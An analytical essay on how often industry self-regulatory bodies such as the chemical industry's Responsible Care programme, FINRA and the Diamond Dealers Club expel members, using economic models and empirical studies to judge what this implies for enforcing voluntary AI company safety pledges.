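# Do Industry Self-Regulatory Bodies Expel Members, and What Does That Predict for AI Safety Pledges?

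## Membership bodies, voluntary codes and the penalties they can impose

In industry self-regulation, the firms of one industry write rules for their own conduct and run or fund a self-regulatory body that decides whether each firm follows them. Chemical makers, advertisers, stockbrokers and timber companies all have such bodies, and many of these promise to discipline firms that break the rules and, as a last resort, to expel them. How often they do so now matters in practice for artificial intelligence. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a list of voluntary safety commitments called the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally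 binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also hope to launch their own standards body by early 2027, according to a report in The Information cited by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but the body's enforcement powers are still unsettled. It is therefore unclear what a company would lose by breaking such a pledge, a question on which older industries have decades of experience.

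### Who controls the body, and what membership is worth

Expulsion hurts a firm only as much as membership helped it, and that varies a great deal with the kind of body.

A trade association is a voluntary, dues-funded organisation of firms in one industry. Executives of member firms sit on its board and set its policy. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, a study of American environmental codes from the early 2000s, lists what the dues pay for: lobbying, legal action, training, market information and group discounts. A few associations also have a voluntary code, a set of conduct rules that no law requires firms to adopt. Nash counted about seven with environmental codes among the thousands of national associations in the United States. The most developed was Responsible Care, which the American Chemistry Council (formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association) made a condition of membership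 in 1989. If a chemical maker lost its membership, the association would lose its dues, but the company would keep its plants, its permits and much of the benefit of the association's lobbying, since favourable laws also cover non-members.

Advertising relies on complaint tribunals. In the United States, the National Advertising Division, an industry-funded body, hears challenges to advertising claims, many of them from competitors. It can hear cases against firms that belong to no industry body, so there is often no membership to revoke. If a firm refuses to take part or comply, the division's strongest step is to refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission, the government agency that polices deceptive advertising.

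The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory body that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business along with its membership. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992), an article in the Journal of Business Ethics, gives securities and advertising as its examples of effective self-regulation and names a government agency alongside each, which may suggest that government backing helps make self-regulation effective.

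A certification scheme offers the right to put a label on a product. The Forest Stewardship Council sets standards for forest management, and independent auditors decide whether a forest or a sawmill meets them. Environmental and social groups vote on its policy alongside companies, so the timber industry does not control it. A firm that fails its audits can lose its certificate and the right to use the label. For grave misconduct, the Council can cut all ties with a company and its corporate group, which it calls disassociation. The American Sustainable Forestry Initiative, by contrast, began in 1994 as a trade association's code for its own members.

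The AI arrangements of 2026 do not fit neatly into this scheme. The White House accord has signatories but, so far, no organisation that could expel one. The same is true of the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented on 4 December and which Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped to develop. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that they are meant to foster a "human-centred" approach to the technology, not to prescribe a regulatory system. The planned standards authority comes closer, since it would be modelled on FINRA, and Stan mentions standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. But expulsion from FINRA is so severe a penalty because of the law, and the three companies now intend to set up the authority without government oversight, after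 a draft executive order stalled in Washington.

### The ladder of penalties

Expulsion means ending a firm's membership against its will because it broke a rule, and it comes last on a longer list of penalties. The chemical examples below come from Nash, and the nuclear one comes from *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a statistical study of Responsible Care.

| Penalty | Example |
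|---|---|
| Private warning | From 1996 the American Chemistry Council gave a board committee the names of members with lagging programmes, and board members and staff urged those firms to do more. |
| Disclosure to peers | In 2000 the same council decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their code performance and to send all of them the ranking. |
| Publication | Britain's Advertising Standards Authority publishes rulings that name the advertiser. |
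| Fine | FINRA fines brokerage firms that break its rules. |
| Suspension | The National Association of Chemical Distributors suspended several members that missed a 1992 deadline for assessing themselves. |
| Referral | The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice passed its own assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. |
| Expulsion | The chemical distributors' association ended the membership of nine companies that refused an on-site audit. |

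The order of severity is not the same for every body. Nash reprints a chart by Michael Lenox that ranks penalties from introspection, through peer pressure and disclosure to peers, up to mandatory fines. Expulsion is in the middle, below both public disclosure and fines. That ranking is reasonable for a trade association. A firm expelled without being publicly named loses some services and a seat at meetings, whereas a published finding reaches its customers and neighbours. The same ranking would be absurd for a stockbroker. Referral to a regulator is hard to rank because its severity depends on what the regulator does with the case.

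Antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another, as King and Lenox point out, so many trade associations can impose mild penalties or expel a member but have few options in between.

Customers and suppliers, acting outside the membership body, can also penalise an offender by refusing to do business with it. Nash considered this "direct and effective". Responsible Care obliged chemical makers to check the firms that distributed their products, and a handful of the manufacturers in one study dropped distributors that fell short. The distributors then wrote their own code, partly to keep the manufacturers as suppliers. It was stricter than the manufacturers' code and required outside audits.

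### Shared reputation and free riding

Competitors have little natural reason to police one another. In most accounts, they start doing so because outsiders cannot tell them apart. Members of an industry are often "tarred by the same brush", as King and Lenox put it. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

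One company's failures can lower its rivals' share prices. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research in which one drug company's recall reduced the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that made the faulty cars. Governments also hold firms responsible as a group. The US federal government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic dumps because it could not establish which companies had filled them. The founding chairman of the nuclear operators' institute concluded from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

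Every firm in an industry benefits from the industry's good reputation, whether or not it helps pay to maintain it, so each is tempted to free ride. Suppose thirty equal firms could each spend $10 million on safer equipment, and each investment would spare the industry $30 million in lost sales and new regulation, spread evenly. A firm would get back only $1 million from its own investment, so it would have no financial reason to make it, even though each firm would gain $30 million if all thirty invested. But a firm large enough to bear half of the industry's losses would get back $15 million from its own $10 million, so it would invest whatever the others did. King and Lenox expected a company like Du Pont to behave this way, and Nash suggests that industries with a few dominant firms are more likely to produce codes.

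A free rider can stay out of the scheme, or it can join and shirk. Shirking members do the body more harm, because membership gives them credibility even though they have changed nothing. A body that does not screen applicants invites adverse selection, in which poor performers join because membership hides their performance. King and Lenox found signs of this in the chemical industry, where firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members.

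Expelling members that shirk their obligations does not remove them from the industry. If an expelled chemical company's plant explodes, the public may still blame the association's remaining members. Members under pressure can also leave voluntarily, and *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* describes how free riding may lead firms to leave and eventually cause such a programme to collapse. An association that depends on dues has good reason to be cautious about penalising its members.

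A self-regulatory body may also serve its members well without changing how they behave. Barnett and King found that chemical accidents did more harm to other firms in the industry after a major crisis, and less once the industry had formed its self-regulatory institution. King and Lenox found no evidence that members cut toxic emissions faster than non-members in the programme's early years. Both findings can be true because a trade association can protect a reputation by working on public perception, and it may never need to expel anyone to do that.

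### How to read an expulsion record

The number of firms a body expels in a year is its number of members multiplied by the share that break the rules, the share of rule-breakers it catches, and the share of those caught that it expels. Suppose two bodies have a hundred members each. In the first, twenty members break the rules, and the body catches two and expels one. In the second, only one member breaks the rules, and the body catches and expels it. Both bodies report one expulsion. A reader therefore cannot determine from a low count alone whether it results from good compliance, weak detection or unwillingness to punish.

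Other evidence can sometimes show why a body has expelled no one. Responsible Care produced no expulsions in its first decade, although the association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently flouted the code. Detection was weak, since members assessed their own progress each year and nobody else had to verify it. The association was also reluctant to punish members, and a board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox could check results independently of the association by using the government's public emissions data. Most industries publish nothing comparable, so outsiders usually have less evidence.

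Whether members are expelled also depends on how the rules are worded. The chemical industry's code on pollution called for "ongoing reduction" of wastes and releases but set no level, and King and Lenox observed that a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices. A firm can hardly breach a rule like that, so a lack of expulsions does not necessarily mean that members behaved well.

Nash reports the American Chemistry Council's position that it had expelled nobody, but also reports that some firms had resigned under pressure to improve. A fair count should therefore include resignations alongside expulsions, though a body rarely explains why a member left, and some leave because of a merger or to save on dues. The chemical distributors' association said publicly that it had terminated memberships but refused to name the companies, so outsiders could not check the reasons and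 customers could not act on them.

Expulsion counts also mean little without the number of members and the number of years. At a rate of one member in a hundred each year, a body with 180 members should expel about 18 in a decade, so a decade with none would be strong evidence that its true rate is lower. At the same rate, a body with six members, the number of companies that signed the White House accord, has a better than even chance of expelling no one in ten years, so a decade without expulsions in so small a group is close to uninformative.

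The reason for each removal matters more than any of these adjustments. A procedural breach is a failure to pay, report or submit to an audit, while a substantive breach is conduct that causes or risks the harm the code exists to prevent. Bodies can prove procedural breaches from their own files, without arguing about chemistry or intent. Some respond by delisting the firm, which means removing it from a public list of participants and may be no more than an administrative step after a missed report. The distributors' association terminated the membership of companies that refused to admit its auditors, but it gave companies that admitted them and were found to have deficient safety management a year to fix the problems and made them pay for the second visit. This policy is defensible because the association can still influence a firm that is willing to be inspected. But it means that the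 expelled companies are the ones that refused inspection, and the worst performers may still be members. The two categories also overlap, because a firm may refuse an audit because of what the auditor would find.

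## When expelling a member pays, for the body and for the member

The threat of expulsion restrains a company only if breaking a rule would cost it more, on average, than it would gain. Suppose a violation would earn the company an amount G, perhaps by sparing it the expense of a safety system. Let d be the chance that the self-regulatory body detects the violation, and e the chance that the body then expels the offender. V is what membership is worth to the company, and F is any other penalty that follows detection, such as a fine. A company that thinks only about money will obey the rule when

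G < d(eV + F)

A body that expels every offender it catches can still fail to deter violations. For example, a hypothetical trade association has no power to fine, so F is zero. Membership is worth $20 million, the association detects 30% of violations, and a company would gain $10 million from this violation. If the association expels one in twenty of the offenders it catches, the company's expected loss is 0.3 × 0.05 × $20 million, or $0.3 million. If it expels all of them, the expected loss rises to $6 million, which is still less than the gain. Even then, the association would deter this violation only if membership were worth more than $33 million or it detected more than half of all violations.

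Fines are a limited way to close the gap, because a member of a voluntary body can resign instead of paying and lose only V. If the association in the example announced a $50 million fine, an offender would leave, and its expected loss would still be $6 million. A smaller fine can work, since a company that faces only a 5% risk of expulsion would pay up to $19 million to keep a membership worth $20 million. But no combination of fines and expulsion can cost a company more than V if it is free to leave. This limit does not apply to penalties that outsiders impose, such as bad publicity or lawsuits, because a company cannot avoid them by resigning. It also does not apply to penalties backed by a law that forbids non-members to trade.

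Most violations are also a matter of degree. *A Repeated Game of Self Regulation* (Núñez Errázuriz, 2000) models a member that chooses how much to cheat. It cheats until another dollar of fraud would add a dollar to the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. A weak threat may therefore reduce cheating without ending it.

### What the body has to lose

The member's calculation takes e as given, but the body chooses it, and it makes the choice after the violation has happened. Expulsion cannot undo the harm by then. A body that looks after its own interests will expel the offender only if

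C > M + R + K

C is the credibility the body gains by showing that it enforces its rules. M is the loss of the member's dues and of some of the body's coverage of the industry. R is the embarrassment of disclosing that a member broke the rules, and K is the likely cost of a lawsuit by the expelled company.

Before any violation, the body wants every member to believe that expulsion is certain, because that belief deters some offences without the body having to expel anyone. Once a member offends, expelling it would bring the losses on the right-hand side, so the body has reasons to make an exception. Members can foresee this, so a written policy of expelling persistent offenders may do little to make them expect expulsion.

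How much an expulsion hurts the association also depends heavily on the size of the offender. If dues are proportional to sales, and a member with a tenth of the industry's sales pays $2 million a year, a member a hundredth of its size pays $20,000. Expelling the larger company would also remove a tenth of the industry from the association's coverage, weakening its claim to speak for the industry to legislators, and the larger company can better afford a long lawsuit. Trade associations tend to rely on such members. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known chemical companies were more likely to belong to the industry's association. Only about 160 of the roughly 1,500 chemical firms in their data belonged in 1996, yet the association's members produced most of the industry's output.

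A body might, however, gain more credibility from expelling a famous company than an obscure one, because the public would notice only the first. But fame also makes the disclosure more embarrassing. On balance, the condition favours expelling small members, a prediction that the securities industry's records can test. A body's willingness to expel small firms is therefore poor evidence that it would expel a leading one.

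### Why a body may conceal what it finds

Embarrassment alone is enough to prevent any disclosure in Núñez Errázuriz's model, though it may look like the least of these costs. The model has a self-regulatory body, one member and a public that buys a "credence good", a product such as legal advice whose quality buyers cannot judge even after buying it. In each period the body decides how closely to watch the member, and the member decides how much to cheat. If the body discovers fraud, it can disclose it or cover it up, but a covered-up fraud may still leak. Consumers see neither the fraud nor the watching. They buy freely until a fraud becomes public, and then buy less.

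Under these assumptions the body never discloses anything, because disclosure is certain to drive consumers away, while concealment only risks it. This holds whether consumers stay away for good or return after a fixed time. The body can still punish the member privately, but outsiders would never see an expulsion. The chemical distributors' association came close to this when it terminated memberships but would not say whose.

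The body may nevertheless have a reason to keep watch, because watching discourages fraud and leaves less of it to leak. Núñez Errázuriz derives the most that the body would be willing to spend on it. Let w be the extra cost of close watching in each period, and let H and L be the body's income when consumers trust it and when they do not. γ is the chance that a discovered fraud leaks, and δ is the value today of a dollar received next period. The chance that the body discovers fraud is p₁ if it watches loosely and p₂ if it watches closely. Close watching pays only if

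w < (H − L) × γδ(p₁ − p₂) / [1 − δ(1 − γp₁)]

Suppose δ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.2. The body would spend up to 49% of the income at stake (H − L) on close watching if every discovered fraud leaked, up to 19% if one in ten did, and less than 3% if one in a hundred did. So a body that can keep nearly all the fraud it discovers secret has little reason to police its members.

The formula also requires p₂ to be smaller than p₁, which is not guaranteed. Close monitoring reduces fraud but exposes more of what remains. If the second effect is stronger, a careful body accumulates more scandals than a careless one and is better off not looking. Even if the inequality holds, a body may have no reason to start policing. If consumers expect no policing, they pay accordingly, and the body has no reputation to protect.

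Núñez Errázuriz finds that a public regulator can help by inspecting the body's files and publishing what it finds, which raises γ. The body would welcome these inspections as long as close watching reduces discoveries overall, because consumers could then take its silence as a good sign. A regulator that looks for fraud directly also reduces fraud if the body was doing nothing. If the body was already vigilant, the effect is less clear, and the body may reduce its own efforts.

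All of this assumes that consumers respond to disclosure by buying less. They might instead conclude that a body which exposes its own members is serious about its rules. Núñez's *A model of self-regulation* (2001) allows for this by making consumers unsure whether the body is vigilant or lax. Disclosure then improves the body's reputation only if consumers think a vigilant body is more likely to find fraud than a lax one, which isn't obvious, since a lax body has more fraud to find. Núñez still concludes that the body has "scant incentive" to monitor quality or expose fraud.

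In *Does self-regulation work?*, Lima and Núñez (2015) had students at the University of Chile play a simplified game. Some played a self-regulatory body, which earned money whenever the students playing the public judged it to be vigilant. When everyone knew that a vigilant body was more likely than a lax one to detect poor service, the students playing the body disclosed 88% of the cases they found, and the public took 84% of disclosures as a sign of vigilance. When everyone knew that a lax body was more likely to detect it, disclosure fell to 35%. In other sessions, players had no such information, which is closer to real life. In the early rounds of those sessions, the students playing the body disclosed about three-quarters of cases, but the public was divided on what a disclosure meant.

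The experiment suggests that people will not always hold honesty against a self-regulatory body, so Núñez Errázuriz's result that it never discloses is probably too strong. But the players had only their reputation to consider, while a real association would also have to weigh dues, coverage and legal costs, all of which favour silence. A powerful member may also press for silence. In *Autorregulación con la posibilidad de corrupción*, a related model in which members can bribe the body, the more likely outcome is more fraud, along with concealment and impunity. A large member can exert similar pressure by threatening to withdraw its dues.

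### Self-regulation under threat of government action

A body may also prefer weak enforcement because its members profit from it. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a client who hires an agent, such as a broker, to invest money. Only the agent sees how well the investment does, so a dishonest agent can report a poor result and keep the difference. The client can encourage honesty by promising a generous fee for good results, and can also rely on the self-regulatory body, which investigates some proportion of reported poor results and penalises agents who lied. The body chooses that proportion to make its members as well off as possible.

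In this model, when the body investigates less, clients have to offer its members larger success fees to keep them honest. The body therefore investigates less often than clients would like, and it investigates at all only because some clients would otherwise take their money elsewhere. The fees do keep members honest, so the body could truthfully report that it had found no fraud and expelled no one, even though its members overcharged every client.

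The body can have reason to investigate more when a government can investigate too. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that the government wants to make clients as well off as possible, that its investigations cost more than the body's, and that it sees how often the body investigates before deciding whether to add its own investigations. The body then investigates just often enough to keep the government from adding any. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, worked through a numerical case. Without a government, the body would investigate 32% of poor results and its members would earn 17 points. If it stayed at 32% once a government could investigate, the government would add investigations and the members' earnings would fall to 10. If the body instead raises its rate to 67%, the government adds none and the members earn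 11. The clients' payoff is then 13 points, up from 7 without a government.

Van Koten and Ortmann then had 168 participants in Prague play the body or the government for ten rounds, using this case and some variations. In the last few rounds, about 50–60% of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with 11% expected by chance, which is moderate support for the theory. The players read their payoffs from a table or a diagram, so the experiment shows that people can learn to respond to these incentives, but not that real associations face them.

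The assumption that the government can observe the body's strictness is crucial. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, considered a body that can announce strict enforcement and then enforce more weakly, with the government finding out only afterwards. In theory, such a body does no investigating and leaves it all to the government, and laboratory experiments supported this prediction too. Van Koten proposed a fairly light remedy, in which an authority checks that the body does what it announced and penalises it if it does not. An expulsion policy is an announcement of this kind, and a body can easily publish one without intending to use it.

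A credible threat of regulation adds to the left-hand side of the body's condition, because expelling an offender may spare the whole industry an unwelcome law. The threat can sometimes come from customers instead. In the model of *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, firms with no active regulator regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott. But a self-regulatory body can weaken the pressure from customers. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) found in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* that a body's investigations can displace the reputational penalties that clients would otherwise impose on agents, which benefits the agents and harms the clients.

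### Traders and diamond dealers

Exclusion seems to have worked best among merchants. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, studied the Maghribi traders, eleventh-century Jewish merchants in the Mediterranean who relied on distant agents to sell their goods. An agent could easily have kept some of the money. In Greif's account, the merchants formed a coalition whose members hired one another as agents, told one another who had cheated, and refused to employ anyone who had cheated a member.

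Greif argues that merchants refused to hire an agent who had cheated only other merchants because a known cheat was more expensive to employ. An honest agent risked losing future commissions from the whole coalition if he cheated. A known cheat had already lost most of those commissions, so an employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Each merchant therefore avoided cheats out of self-interest, and no central body had to decide whether an expulsion was worthwhile. In the terms used above, e was close to one because M was close to zero.

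Historians disagree about whether this coalition existed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, re-examined Greif's examples and concluded that none of them shows a coalition at work. They argue that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce their agreements, although some also belonged to a web of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement. Greif rejected the criticism in *Contract enforcement and institutions among the Maghribi Traders*. His argument about incentives is sound whoever is right about the history. But if Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders in the best-known case of exclusion without law did rely on the legal system.

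More recent evidence comes from the diamond trade, which the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described in *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992). Members of New York's Diamond Dealers Club agree to take their disputes to the club's arbitrators instead of to court. If a dealer ignores a ruling, the club can suspend or expel the dealer and tell diamond exchanges in other countries. Dealers often hand over valuable stones on trust, so G can be large, but V is larger still, because a dealer whom nobody trusts can hardly work in the trade. Here too the law plays some part, since a court can enforce an arbitrator's award.

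Both groups could also detect violations more easily. When a diamond dealer fails to pay, the victim is another dealer, who notices at once and has good reason to complain. A chemical company that neglects safety mostly endangers its neighbours, and its competitors may not learn of it until there is an accident. An AI company that skipped a promised safety test would be in a similar position. Its rivals might never find out, and they could carry on without it, or compete with it, much as before. For such a company d and V may both be low, so the success of exclusion among merchants is weak evidence that it would work in the chemical or AI industries.

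### Smaller penalties, norms and shame

Expulsion is also hard to match to the offence. A Cato Institute paper on stock exchanges notes that an exchange's main threat against a company is delisting its shares, which may be too harsh for some violations and too mild for others. It suggests writing fines into the listing agreement. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals, made a broader case for graduated sanctions in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the long-lasting arrangements she examined, a first offence usually brought a small penalty, and penalties grew with the seriousness of the offence and with repetition. A small penalty reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that cheats get caught, while a heavy one may embitter a person who broke the rule once, in a bad year, and would otherwise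 have gone back to obeying it.

Graduated penalties have another advantage, which follows from the two conditions. In the earlier example, an offender who was caught had a 5% chance of losing a $20 million membership. A $1 million fine for every offender caught would deter at least as well, since at a 30% rate of detection either penalty costs an offender $0.3 million on average. The body is much more likely to impose the fine, because it keeps the member, its dues and its share of the industry. Where antitrust law prevents competitors from fining one another, a body loses much of this advantage. Graduated penalties are also poorly suited to violations that are very profitable or do irreversible harm the first time, because a mild first penalty will not deter them and there may be no second violation to punish more heavily.

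Ostrom's communities also had a stronger and more direct reason to enforce their rules than trade associations do. A fisherman who exhausts the fishery damages his own livelihood and that of people he knows, while a chemical company's pollution hurts other chemical companies only through the industry's reputation. King and Lenox pointed out that most research on successful self-regulation had concerned natural resources such as fisheries.

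Scholars disagree about whether a self-regulatory body needs formal penalties. Many economists hold that without penalties, shirking and adverse selection will undo any code. Others believe that membership itself can change how companies behave. King and Lenox describe three ways this might happen. Executives may feel ashamed when their peers learn at a meeting that their company is lagging. A code may also change what managers consider their responsibility, as when chemical makers began to accept some responsibility for products that had left the plant. And companies may learn better methods from one another in workshops or from the code itself.

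These effects fit into the member's condition. Shame is a form of F that costs the body little and requires no fine or public announcement. New norms make a violation less attractive to the people who would have to commit it, and better methods make compliance cheaper, so both reduce G. It is therefore quite plausible that bodies can do without penalties for improvements that nearly pay for themselves, such as cutting waste, but much less plausible when obeying the rule means giving up a large profit. Shame also depends on detection, since executives cannot embarrass a colleague whose failings they do not know about. Responsible Care, with its weak detection, was therefore a hard test of these informal pressures.

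## Peer pressure without expulsion in the chemical industry

Responsible Care began in Canada, as Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004) describe in their case study *Responsible Care*. In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people living more than six kilometres from its plants judged it by the chemical industry as a whole. The industry was slow to act on this finding. The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association had written a non-binding, one-page statement of principles in 1979, and in 1983 a dozen members agreed to sign it. When the association then asked the rest to sign, several balked, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might use the statement against them after an accident. The Bhopal disaster and a poll showing wide public distrust led the association in 1984 to make commitment to the statement a condition of membership.

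Members of the American manufacturers' association ratified their own version in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. For example, a chemical maker had to plan for emergencies with its neighbours and check how distributors handled its products. In principle, a company that ignored the codes could lose its membership, but at first the association had no way of knowing which companies were ignoring them.

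### How the pressure increased

Each member's chief executive signed its yearly self-assessment, but according to Nash, these reports had few consequences in the early years. The association set no deadline for putting the codes into practice, and wrote in 1993 that companies "move at the pace that's right for them". Only a consultant, who added up the results for the whole membership, saw individual companies' reports.

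In 1996 the board gave a committee the names of the laggards. It also set the end of 1999 as the deadline for members to have every practice in place. From 1998 each company had to set itself at least one performance goal and report publicly on its progress. The ranking of 2000 let every member see how it compared with the others. All of a company's fellow members could now see its failings, whereas about a decade earlier only one consultant could. This should have made shame a stronger penalty. But the association distributed the ranking only to members, so customers and neighbours could not act on it.

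From the mid-1990s, members could also volunteer for an outside check. A consultant hired by the association put together a team of chemical industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team interviewed staff, walked around the plant and talked to neighbours. It checked whether a company had a written plan for a transport accident, for example, but not whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. About half of all members had gone through the process by July 2000.

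The programme required members to make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 an activist group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested this by phoning 192 member facilities with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58% responded and that 17% of those, about 19 facilities, answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information. Failing to answer a stranger's questions is a minor fault, and some of the people who answered the phone may not have known about the rule. But the failures were widespread, anyone could detect them, and they led to no expulsions, so weak detection cannot fully explain the association's record.

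Some of the pressure for independent audits came from customers. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The association tried to persuade them that Responsible Care was at least equivalent, but Ford wanted an independent auditor. By 2002, according to Li and colleagues, government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements, and companies had begun to distance themselves from it. In June 2002 the association approved mandatory third-party certification. Members had to obtain it from 2005, complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

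### A record without expulsions

Nash's account of the American association includes resignations but no expulsions. In King and Lenox's data, companies that gave up membership between 1991 and 1996 polluted more than non-members in the same lines of business, but so did members in general, and there was little difference between those that left and those that stayed. Departures were therefore not ridding the association of its worst polluters in those years, though most of that period came before the board started singling out laggards.

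The Canadian association came closer to expelling a member. By 1998 only two companies had left over Responsible Care, according to the vice-president in charge of it. The association had asked one to leave because it was not consulting the public as required, and the other had left because it disagreed with the programme's advertising. The vice-president gave peer pressure much of the credit for the low number. Chief executives met every quarter in regional groups to compare progress, and few wanted to tell the others they had failed.

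A Canadian company did not automatically lose its certification for breaking environmental law. In 1995 Tioxide, then a member, received the largest penalty in the history of the country's federal environmental legislation. The association's policy was to treat a violation as a "red flag" and judge each case on its merits. As Moffet and colleagues explain, its officials recognised that keeping an offender could damage the programme's credibility, but that expelling it would end their influence over it. That argument is weak for a company that has ignored years of pressure, because the association already has little influence over it.

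In 2012, 21 state legislators asked the American association to expel Albemarle, Chemtura and ICL Industrial Products, the world's three main makers of brominated flame retardants (Johnson, 2012, *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms*). The Chicago Tribune had accused the companies of misrepresenting the science on their products' benefits and health risks. The association replied that Responsible Care was "primarily an industry performance measurement and reporting initiative". On that reading, a company that reported its figures could remain in good standing however it treated legislators. But the alleged conduct is hard to reconcile with two commitments in the programme's original principles: to report health hazards promptly to officials and the public, and to help government create responsible laws.

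Expelling these companies would also have been awkward. Albemarle's chief executive had until recently chaired a board-level committee that oversaw the association's chemical safety programmes, according to Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families. The campaign group demanded the expulsions in *Chemical Industry Challenged to Repudiate Unethical Members*, but the association does not appear to have expelled any of the three.

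It is unclear whether the association has expelled anyone else since Nash wrote. No expulsion seems to have become public, but an association can end a membership without announcing it. The American Chemistry Council's current overview of the programme, *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, states that companies must have third-party audits but lists no penalty for failing one. The older policy of revoking the membership of persistent offenders may still be in force. Chemical Processing reported in *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* that the Canadian association agreed in February 2026 to make the American certification model the only way for its members to meet the programme's certification requirements. Companies in both countries will therefore face the same kind of audit.

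### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested whether peer pressure worked without expulsions. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories above a certain size have reported their emissions since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, giving more weight to those for which federal law requires emergency action after smaller spills. A pound of arsenic, for example, counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.

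They then predicted each facility's emissions from its number of employees and its narrowly defined industry in that year. A facility's "relative emissions" are the gap between its actual emissions and this prediction, in standard deviations. A company's score is the average of its facilities' relative emissions, with more weight on larger facilities. A company therefore does not score badly merely for being large or making a product that is dirty to produce.

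King and Lenox base their finding that dirtier companies were more likely to be members on a statistical model of membership in 1990. The coefficient on relative emissions is 0.237, with a standard error of 0.069. For a company with a 9% chance of belonging, an increase of one standard deviation in relative emissions corresponds to a rise in that chance to about 13%. Companies in dirtier lines of business were also more likely to belong. Companies with high emissions also have the most to learn from their peers, so their higher rate of membership need not be adverse selection.

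King and Lenox next asked whether members reduced their relative emissions faster than non-members between 1990 and 1996. They used four methods to estimate how membership affected each year's improvement. A negative estimate means that members improved more slowly.

| Comparison | Effect of membership | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Companies, adjusting for size, sector and other traits | −0.045 | 0.014 |
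| Companies, each against its own record | −0.070 | 0.040 |
| Facilities, adjusting for size, sector and other traits | −0.021 | 0.008 |
| Facilities, each against its own record | −0.009 | 0.021 |

All four estimates are negative, but only the two that adjust for measured traits are statistically significant. The other two better account for unmeasured differences between companies, but they rely only on companies that joined or left during the period, and the number of members in the data grew only from 130 to 160. Of these two, the company-level estimate still has a margin of error of roughly −0.15 to +0.01, which excludes all but a very small benefit, while the facility-level estimate is compatible with a small effect in either direction. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that membership did harm, but more confident that it did not help.

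King and Lenox also compared these years with the three before the programme. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. The association could therefore have pointed to a large fall in pollution since the programme began, even though its members had done no better than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped unintentionally by directing outside attention to the companies that had not joined.

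Some of the gap may come from the data. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, or needed fewer employees to produce the same output, and either would make them look dirtier than they were. The models also account for only a small part of the variation in improvement, which tends to come in jumps when a company installs new equipment.

A more serious difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. If those that found pollution hardest to reduce were the keenest to join, they would have improved slowly with or without the programme. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to solve this problem by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly affect the plant being studied. Some of these influences came from the company's other plants. In their example, local pressure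 forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That makes joining Responsible Care cheaper, so Dow joins, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant although nothing else has changed there. They used this kind of variation to estimate how membership itself affected a plant's pollution.

They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution was falling by 4% a year across the sample, so the increase cancelled out three to four years of progress. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another, which is questionable within a single company. In the Dow example, however, if that assumption were wrong, the programme would look better than it was, because the Louisiana plant would become cleaner for reasons unrelated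 to membership.

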